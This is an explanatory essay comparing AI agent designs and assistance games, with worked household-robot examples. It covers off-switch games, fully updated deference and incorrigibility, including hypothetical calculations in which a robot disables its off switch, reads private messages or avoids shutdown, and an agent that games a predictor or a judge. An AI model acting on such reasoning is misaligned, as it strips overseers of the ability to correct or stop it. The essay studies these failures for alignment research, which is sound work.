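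Editing an agent's utility function works only if the old goal isn't also stored elsewhere in the agent. Many planners save time by considering only the plans that a trained network suggests. Suppose engineers give a household robot a new utility function that penalizes noise, but the network was trained under the old one. If every plan it suggests involves running the dishwasher at night, the robot will pick the quietest cycle and never consider waiting until morning. A value function trained on the old utility causes the same problem, as AlphaZero's would if the rules of chess changed.

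Knowing an agent's objective does not make its individual actions easy to predict. Anyone who plays a strong chess program can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. With a kitchen robot, the specific actions matter because they cause the side effects. If the robot uses a planner rather than an ordinary policy, engineers can inspect the plan and its predicted outcomes before the robot acts. But the inspection shows only what the world model predicts, and an intensive search favors plans that score well because of errors in the utility function or world model.

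The fourth claim is partly right. A planner whose utility scored coins correctly would have gone after the moved coin in CoinRun. But a learned utility also comes from training, and if people had judged only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the utility network could have learned to give high scores for reaching that end. In RLHF, the reward model can fail to match people's judgments, and the policy can fail to pursue what the reward model scores highly. An explicit-objective agent avoids the second failure, as long as no value function or other trained component steers its choices toward something else.

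### LeCun's guardrail costs

Yann LeCun's "objective-driven AI" is the proposal closest to the household planner. In slides from 2023, LeCun (2023) describes an agent with a task objective, which measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and a guardrail objective, made up of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes both. If the planner adds the costs together, it chooses

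$$a^{*}_{1:T}=\arg\min_{a_{1:T}}\Big[C_{\text{task}}(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_{\text{guard}}(s_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state that the world model predicts after $t$ actions. Human values enter through both costs. People set the task, and designers write the guardrails.

A guardrail in this formula is a penalty, so the agent will violate it when the alternative has a larger penalty. If the penalty is 6 for dirty dishes at breakfast and 4 for noise after 9 p.m., the robot will run the dishwasher at 10. Engineers could forbid noise altogether, but a strict enough rule would also stop the robot from washing dishes by hand, which makes some noise too. Making the guardrail terms immutable keeps the agent from changing them, but the terms could still be wrong.

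Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules and assumes that each is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in its input would change the cost. A planner could therefore keep adjusting its actions to lower the predicted cost. This is efficient, but it also makes it easier for the planner to reach actions whose predicted cost is wrong. The design also includes a critic that learns to forecast future costs. Byrnes's argument about value functions applies to the critic, since a fixed guardrail doesn't guarantee that its forecasts are accurate.

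In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) says the aim is to build systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". In a later Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he still described systems that learn world models from sensory input and plan actions to fulfill an objective. Neither description is evidence about how well guardrail costs would restrain a capable planner.

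### Proving that a system meets a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a quantitative guarantee in place of a cost function. Their designs have a world model, a verifier, and a safety specification, through which human values enter. The verifier must show that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model, for example by proving an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

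For the household robot, a specification might be "the chance of waking the baby tonight stays below 5%". The world model would have to cover every effect of the robot that bears on the baby's sleep, but not the whole house. It should be cautious where it is uncertain. If the dishwasher's noise might reach the baby's room at anything from 30 to 45 decibels, the proof should still hold at 45. But if the model leaves out a metal tray that rattles on top of the dishwasher, the proof can be valid even though the real chance of waking the baby is above 5%.

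The difficulty grows when the parts are neural networks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it is hard to prove anything about the safety of such networks, so most designs of this kind either avoid them or depart significantly from how developers train leading models. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests having neural networks propose proofs and conventional software check them. Nobody then has to trust the network that wrote the proof, but people still have to trust the world model and the specification. A specification for "don't wake the baby" is much easier to write than one for "be a good guest in this family's home".

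### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose removing the goal altogether. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of acting on the world). Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and act only by answering questions with probabilities. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine averages their predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is.

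Averaging across theories matters when the most likely theory predicts a low risk. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the kitchen walls are thick and a 30% chance that they are thin. Running the dishwasher has a 5% chance of waking the baby if the walls are thick and a 90% chance if they are thin. A system that uses only the more likely theory reports a risk of 5%. A Scientist AI should report 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 30.5%. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the risk is too high.

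The latest version comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a Scaffold, ordinary code that decides what to do with them. Developers never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers or choose between versions of it on that basis. They also label its training data so that a sentence in a document counts as evidence that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true.

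Value statements get the same treatment, so "Torture is wrong" becomes "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'". The Predictor can therefore learn much about what people value without adopting those values, and Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that it will converge on moral truth. The human values meant to guide action enter when people decide which events count as harm, how much risk to accept and what criteria the Scaffold should use. The Scaffold may have to choose between predictions that would each come true if announced. For example, announcing that a bank will fail might cause a run on it, while announcing that it is sound might prevent one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that under this design the Scaffold makes such choices using criteria that people write down in advance and can audit.

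The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof groups possible Predictors by how well they score in training. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. As a made-up example, if $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards consequences. The safety case depends more on the second argument, since $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be large if training happened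 to favor an inner optimizer.

The argument also concerns a system that nobody has built to full specification. Bengio and colleagues list what labeling the training data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. It also states that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor, which LawZero is now researching.

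That last exclusion matters most here. If the Scaffold uses the Predictor to find which of a million plans would most please the family, then carries out that plan, the whole system is an explicit-objective agent. Even if the Predictor is perfectly honest, how much a plan would please the family can still be the wrong thing to maximize. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and acting on the answers. A Scaffold that only vetoes a few plans from another system searches much less, so it is less likely to select a plan because of an error in the Predictor.

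### The case for trained policies

An objective can be easy to understand and still fail to capture what people want. Bengio and colleagues retell the (probably untrue) story of a factory that had to produce a certain number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When its managers changed the quota to weight, it made a few enormous nails. Everyone understood both quotas, but neither required the nails to be useful. An agent that maximizes such an objective will follow it to the extreme, whereas a policy trained on examples of useful nails might have no single quantity to push that far.

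A policy can also contain many partial values, such as habits of tidiness, quiet and care with the teapot, each of which influences some of its actions. If one is slightly wrong, the others may still prevent the worst results. In a discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth similarly observes that most people act largely out of habit, and that someone whose planning had a single fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly, unlike a normal human. But Byrnes warns that acting on one partial value can eliminate the others, so having many does not guarantee protection.

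The other advantage of trained policies is capability. Bengio and colleagues observe that planning with a separate world model dominates in games and simulations where engineers can supply the model, but has generally been less successful where the agent has to learn it. Today's leading general-purpose systems are language models trained end to end. A safer but less capable design may lose out to them. It may also be unable to supervise them because, according to Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards.

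### Plans inside a trained policy

The case for trained policies assumes that they don't search for extreme plans, but a network may learn to plan even if nobody built it to. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. The agent had no separate planner or world model. Its network had three layers, which updated their memory three times before each move, and it trained on 250 million moves. At Sokoban, agents of this type outperform MuZero, which has a built-in planner.

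The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the network's activity. A probe with only 160 adjustable numbers did far better than one given only the board. Across the grid, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to change a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

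To test whether the plans influenced behavior, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then altered the network's activity to represent "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, it also shows results for alterations of similar size taken from untrained probes.

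| Layer altered | Agent's route | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes outperformed the untrained ones in every comparison, though the untrained probes' results varied widely. The plans also emerged as the agent began to benefit from extra time to think. During the first 50 million moves of training, versions of the agent whose plans the probes could read more accurately gained more from that extra time.

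This is strong evidence of planning in one agent in one fully visible, predictable puzzle. Bush and colleagues report further evidence from a version of Pac-Man and from a different kind of network, but leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan. Their result still undermines the assumption that an agent built without an explicit planner will not plan. If a trained policy does plan, it may pose the same dangers as an agent with an explicit planner, but without a scoring component that engineers can inspect or replace.

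### Writing the objective in the prompt

Many AI agents today combine features of both designs, because a language model receives its objective as text. Bengio and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which a model trained only to predict human writing receives a description of goals before each action and writes what a person with those goals would presumably write.

The family can read the instruction "keep the kitchen quiet after nine" and change it to "after eight", and the robot will probably behave differently that evening. It will probably also interpret the instruction sensibly, rather than sit motionless all night to avoid making a sound. But no component maximizes the instruction. The policy observes the text, and training determines how the policy responds. The partly trained o3 gave an even number even though its prompt contained a readable request for an odd one.

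Attackers can also easily change an objective written as text. Bengio and colleagues note that adversarial prompts can override both a model's earlier training and its instructions. A written objective therefore makes it easy to see and change what people asked for, but not to verify that the model is pursuing it.

### Redirecting an internal search

Wentworth's 2022 proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", would turn a trained policy into an explicit-objective agent. It assumes that the network has learned both a concept suitable as a target, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search that can work toward different targets. Engineers would use interpretability tools to find the concept and the search, then connect the concept directly to the search as its target.

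If engineers could set the network's target themselves, that would solve inner alignment, but they would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth thinks they would probably have to compose the target in the network's internal language rather than find it there, and set it again as training changed the network. Wentworth doesn't consider this method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

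The discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* centers on whether networks contain a search that engineers could redirect. One commenter pointed out that a network with a budget of $10^{15}$ calculations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It has to consider a few good ones, so most of the work is in generating them, and the process that generates them may be specific to the old goal. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts are general. For instance, straight-line distance, which ignores a maze's walls, helps in finding a path between any two points in the maze.

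Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Its search could in principle aim for the largest number of pawns instead of a win, but its methods for quickly judging who is winning would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Engineers who redirect a network might therefore end up with a much less capable one. Wentworth's best counterexample is people, who seem to have a search that accepts many targets. A colleague, for instance, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, organized weekly online events and set a website's moderation policies. But people also learn each new job by practicing it, so the example doesn't show that redirection would be easy.

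The Sokoban experiment supports only part of the proposal. It shows that researchers can locate a plan in a trained network and change it. But they changed the agent's route and left its goal the same, counting a trial as a success only if the agent still got every box onto a target. Demonstrating retargeting would require making the same network competently pursue a different goal, such as pushing all the boxes into one corner.

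### When each design has the advantage

An explicit objective is safer when people can check the utility over the outcomes the planner can reach, and when the world model includes the side effects they care about. A warehouse robot with a few hundred routes and a rule against entering occupied aisles nearly meets both conditions. Engineers can sometimes prove that the robot obeys the rule, and they can change it quickly. The advantage shrinks as the range of plans grows, because the utility then has to be right about outcomes that nobody thought to check.

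A trained policy is safer when people can recognize good behavior but can't define it, deployment resembles training, and mistakes are small enough to correct. In conversation, for example, people disagree about what makes a reply kind, and one clumsy reply rarely does lasting harm. This advantage weakens if the policy learns to plan far ahead toward a goal that developers can't identify.

An open-ended agent that can take irreversible actions meets neither set of conditions. For such an agent, adding a separate predictor that can veto actions may help more than choosing between the two designs, as long as the predictor is capable enough to foresee the harm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing such a predictor with other, partly independent controls. Developers would also have to avoid training the agent on the predictor's verdicts, because the agent could learn to maximize approval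 by proposing harmful plans that the predictor fails to recognize.

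## Acting under uncertainty about what people want

An explicit-objective agent can act on an overrated plan because it treats its learned utility as final. Engineers could instead build an agent that assumes people know the right utility and it doesn't. Such an agent has reasons to ask questions, learn from corrections and, under some conditions, let people switch it off.

### The assistance game

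Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition of an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ is a parameter that encodes what the person wants. At the start, chance picks $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees the result. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximizes

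$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The robot doesn't observe the reward, so it has to infer $\theta$ from what the person does.

In a simpler design, inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches somebody act, infers a reward function that would explain the actions, and then maximizes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with this. First, a robot that watched a person get coffee every morning and adopted the reward it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. An assistance game avoids this because the robot's objective is always the person's reward, and only its beliefs about that reward change. Second, somebody who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot very little. A good teacher would show it the spare coffee and explain what to do about a pot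 left on the hot plate, and a good pupil would ask what the steam button does. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for such lessons, because it assumes that the person acts as though alone.

In an assistance game, a person can do better by choosing an action that teaches the robot what they want, even if another action is worth slightly more in itself. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and only the person knows $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the best joint solution,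 the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting as though alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Silent watching is also limited because, as in the training of policies, the same action can be best for two different goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that seeing such an action can leave the robot unable to tell the goals apart, even if it assumes the person is perfectly rational. A parent who knew that the robot was trying to learn could choose an action that better distinguishes the goals.

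### Why an uncertain robot would let people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action can take it at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If the robot waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off has a utility of 0.

Suppose the household robot is considering throwing out some old jars at the back of the fridge. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that they hold forgotten leftovers, in which case throwing them out is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that one holds a parent's sourdough starter, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off has a utility of 0. If the robot waits, and the parent never errs, the parent will let it throw out the leftovers but switch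 it off if one of the jars holds the starter. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If $U$ is the utility of the action, waiting for a person who never errs is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, and the better of the other two options is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, which can't be larger. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot defers only because the parent's decision carries information it lacks, so it needs no built-in tendency to obey. If it believed that the parent pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

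### When the robot trusts its own judgment more

Real parents make mistakes. Suppose the jars have gathered dust for months, and the robot is now 99% sure they hold leftovers. Throwing them out immediately is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. If the parent makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.89, so the robot throws out the jars without asking.

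| Robot's probability that the jars hold leftovers | Act at once | Wait for a parent who never errs | Wait for a parent who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

With this parent, the robot stops deferring once its probability passes about 0.947. At 0.99, it would defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time.

Overriding a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot's calculation uses its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that the advantage of waiting is

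$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is the slope of that curve, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track what the action is worth. The second is what overruling would cost if it happened at random.

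In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, though the formula might suggest making it as uncertain as possible. Extra doubt made it wait more and achieve less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot that is too sure of itself and one that asks about everything.

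*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats a person's decision as a message to a robot that defers to them, and finds that the person has no incentive to mislead it.

### Fully updated deference

The robot defers because the parent knows something it doesn't. In an article on the problem of fully updated deference, Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent would see that it could do better by learning what the parent knows and then acting on it without supervision. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges this possibility for agents that have other sources of information about what people want.

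Suppose the robot, back at a probability of 0.6, could disable its off switch and read the family's messages, which would show with 99% accuracy whether the starter is in the jars. This plan is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 20 = 5.86, more than the 4.6 from waiting for a parent who errs 10% of the time. Waiting for a parent who never errs is worth slightly more, 6, but that advantage can disappear because shutdown also ends the robot's later work. Suppose that work is worth 1, and the parent can refuse only by switching the robot off for good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 11 = 6.6, and learning alone is worth 5.86 + 1 = 6.86. An agent that expects to learn can reason this way in advance, so it may resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

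Designers could try to give the agent uncertainty that no evidence can resolve. But if people's behavior carried no information about the right utility, the agent would have no reason to defer to them and would act on the average of its candidate utilities. If people's behavior does carry information, the agent can learn from watching them, and the original problem returns.

This is dangerous only if the agent finishes learning with the wrong utility function, because people would have no reason to switch off an agent that had learned the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI isn't sure what the color is, so it asks people, and once they have answered "red" it has no further use for them.

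The same post includes replies from Stuart Russell, a coauthor of both 2016 papers and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell maintains that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He thinks that seeing why requires following the AI's beliefs as they gradually converge from a weak prior (one that commits it to very little). He also rejects the complaint that designers have only replaced the problem of writing down human values with the problem of writing down a rule for learning them. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, he argues, but writing an algorithm that finds it is real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but objects that if the rule is wrong, the agent will pursue the result just as stubbornly as it would a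 hand-written utility function.

Russell's argument is good for an agent that has learned little about what people want, because a parent lunging for the switch is then among the best evidence it has. Yudkowsky's argument is better for an agent that has nearly finished learning, since one more press of the switch will hardly change its beliefs. Whether people still need the switch at that point depends on whether the agent's prior allowed for the right answer about what they want.

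### When the prior is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which an agent's uncertainty about what a person wants doesn't make it follow their instructions. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preference parameter $\theta$, which is hidden from the agent. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error when entering this reward function, in which case the agent believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. An agent with this error prefers the risky action whatever it learns about $\theta$, so no instruction can change its choice.

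In 5% of games the agent is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected payoff is negative however well the person plays. An ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it.

Carey next considers an agent hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The person can ask for the safe action and switch the agent off if it takes the risky path, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the places where the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound agent shut down instead of working. A reward equal to what the agent would have earned by carrying on works if avoiding the switch would lower its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch brings a small gain, such as spare parts.

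This is consistent with the off-switch theorems, which assume that the agent's beliefs are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named errors in the agent's model as a subject for later work. A weak prior would help, since it might include the right reward function among many others. But Carey argues that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations, any of which could contain the fatal mistake.

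Another remedy is a trial period in which the agent obeys every order and checks whether its model would have predicted those orders. If the model predicted them badly, the agent defers permanently. This catches many errors, but not errors in how the agent classifies its own actions. Suppose the household robot can't distinguish "switch off" from "stand by" and always stands by. It will never switch off, even though its model will predict the family's orders perfectly.

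Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and gives the agent no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system is quite feasible within the assistance-game framework. The family's safety would then depend much more on that module than on the robot's uncertainty about their wishes.

### What the robot can see and the person can't

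Even with a correct prior and a person who never errs, an agent's best policy may involve acting without permission. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an assistant that helps somebody delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether its code is in the old style or the new. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

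| Operating system | Running old-style code | Running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by agreeing only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to 1.75. This works partly because the person can infer from being asked that the code is new-style.

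Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer in optimal play if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less often. In another version of the game, showing the person the full version number instead of only its first digit has this effect, even though it raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send the person a limited set of messages can also reduce how often it defers. Always deferring is again guaranteed to be optimal only if the assistant can report everything it has observed.

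A defender of assistance games can reply that these policies are unobjectionable because they give the person the highest payoff. That seems right in the file example. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in a formal game may leave out some of what people want, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff is a concern. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. The disagreement therefore depends on how accurate the reward function is, as it did in Carey's games, although here the assistant has a reason to avoid shutdown even when its reward function is perfect.

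### An assistant with more than 10^400 possible goals

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* also raised the practical objection that nobody knew how to give a deep neural network this kind of uncertainty. Researchers had solved only small assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) had exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions and dropped the assumption that the person is rational, but games with more than about ten possible goals remained rare.

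*AssistanceZero* reports a much larger one. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a person sees the plan of a house but an assistant doesn't. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions and place or break blocks. They gain a point for each correct change and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

The researchers first tried PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Early in training, the assistant usually placed blocks wrongly and lost reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. They tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, but warned that it might then stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

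Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero with a network that has four outputs: a policy, a value function, a prediction of the goal and a prediction of the person's next action. A search simulates possible continuations and scores each simulated step by

$$\hat R=\sum_\theta \hat p(\theta\mid h')\,R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$$

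where $\hat p(\theta\mid h')$ is the predicted probability of goal $\theta$ after the history $h'$, which includes the simulated step. As under Dewey's rule, the assistant therefore has a reason to value actions after which the person is likely to reveal more.

The table shows results on 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The "person" was a model that imitates human players.

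| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search at run time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

An assistant trained with a poor model of people might fail with real ones. Simulated people designed to maximize reward finished 96% or 97% of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. The best model of people combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five players, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

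Real players then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed players. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest.

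These results answer the objection that assistance games can't work with deep networks, at least for building houses. They are weaker evidence about safety. The game had no off switch, and the assistant's training houses came from the same collection as the test houses, so its prior was close to ideal. The researchers also didn't compare the assistant with full RLHF, which they found hard to apply to single moves in such a game.

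### Where the assistant's objective resides

The last two rows of the table complicate the idea of an agent that acts under uncertainty about a utility. The assistant looks like an explicit-objective agent when it uses search, but it does equally well without search, to within the margin of error. Its actions then come from the policy output alone, without using the reward formula or the probabilities in $\hat p$.

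This is possible because training pushed the policy toward whatever the search recommended. Search is needed to produce good training targets, but the trained policy can then act without it. Suppose the designers decided that glass blocks should count double. An assistant that still used search would start to favor glass immediately, though its old policy and value function would limit the shift. Without search, it would keep building as before until someone retrained it.

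A player's correction, by contrast, takes effect immediately in both versions. The network takes the game's history as input, so a broken block changes its later actions even when no search is running. Something in the network must therefore track what this player wants. But training has fixed how the network responds to such evidence, and the theorems about optimal assistants don't apply to a network that has only learned to imitate one. Such a network could learn a different goal in training, as the CoinRun agent did, and pursue it in a house unlike any in its training.

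The same question would arise for language models. The researchers suggest treating each message as an action and a written description of a task as the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another, given the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would get no reward for fooling the simulated user if the judge noticed. But the assistant could learn to pursue the judge's approval instead of the user's goal. After training, developers would again have a policy with no separate objective.

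### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

An assistant that has never met a person before has to learn what that person's actions mean. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round the person sees a preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The measure of failure is assistance regret:

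$$\alpha\cdot(\text{total reward of the best fixed pair of policies})-(\text{total reward the players earned})$$

The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have done best over all $T$ rounds. Finding it by brute force is impractical even in small games, since ten preferences and ten actions for each player give $10^{20}$ pairs. The researchers give efficient algorithms for $\alpha=1-1/e$, or about 0.63, with regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, and in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. If they start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, regret grows only as about $T^{1/2}$. Reducing the shortfall per round tenfold then takes about 100 times as many rounds, rather than 10,000 times as many.

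The 63% figure is a worst-case guarantee, and players may do much better in ordinary games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The person, too, has to follow a particular learning algorithm. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which the robot in the original game could not do, so a real system would need some reliable sign of how satisfied the person was. Running time also grows with the number of possible preferences, which rules out problems like Minecraft, where there are $10^{400}$ of them. Preferences may change from round to round but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that influences what people want.

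### People without a single utility function

Every result so far assumes there is a $\theta$ to find. Astral Codex Ten doubts that people have utility functions at all. People want different things on different days, are sometimes wrong about what they want, and can want something while rejecting its consequences. An assistance game doesn't settle which of these wants count, so designers have to decide.

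In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes the more basic objection that assuming a utility function is itself a moral commitment presented as a modeling choice. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he is right, no utility function can represent them completely, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. A designer could keep separate scores and leave some pairs unranked, but the agent still has to act. Spizzirri argues that it must then weight the scores, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which isn't practical at scale.

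Assuming that people have a utility function can also weaken a robot's deference to them. Suppose a parent chooses clean dishes on half the evenings and a quiet house on the other half, because neither consideration outweighs the other. Such a robot could conclude that the parent values the two equally. It could test this by offering to polish the glasses as well, which should make the parent choose clean dishes every time. If the parent still chooses quiet on half the evenings, the robot has to attribute this to error and will rate the parent as less reliable. In the off-switch game, a robot overrides a person sooner when it considers them unreliable.

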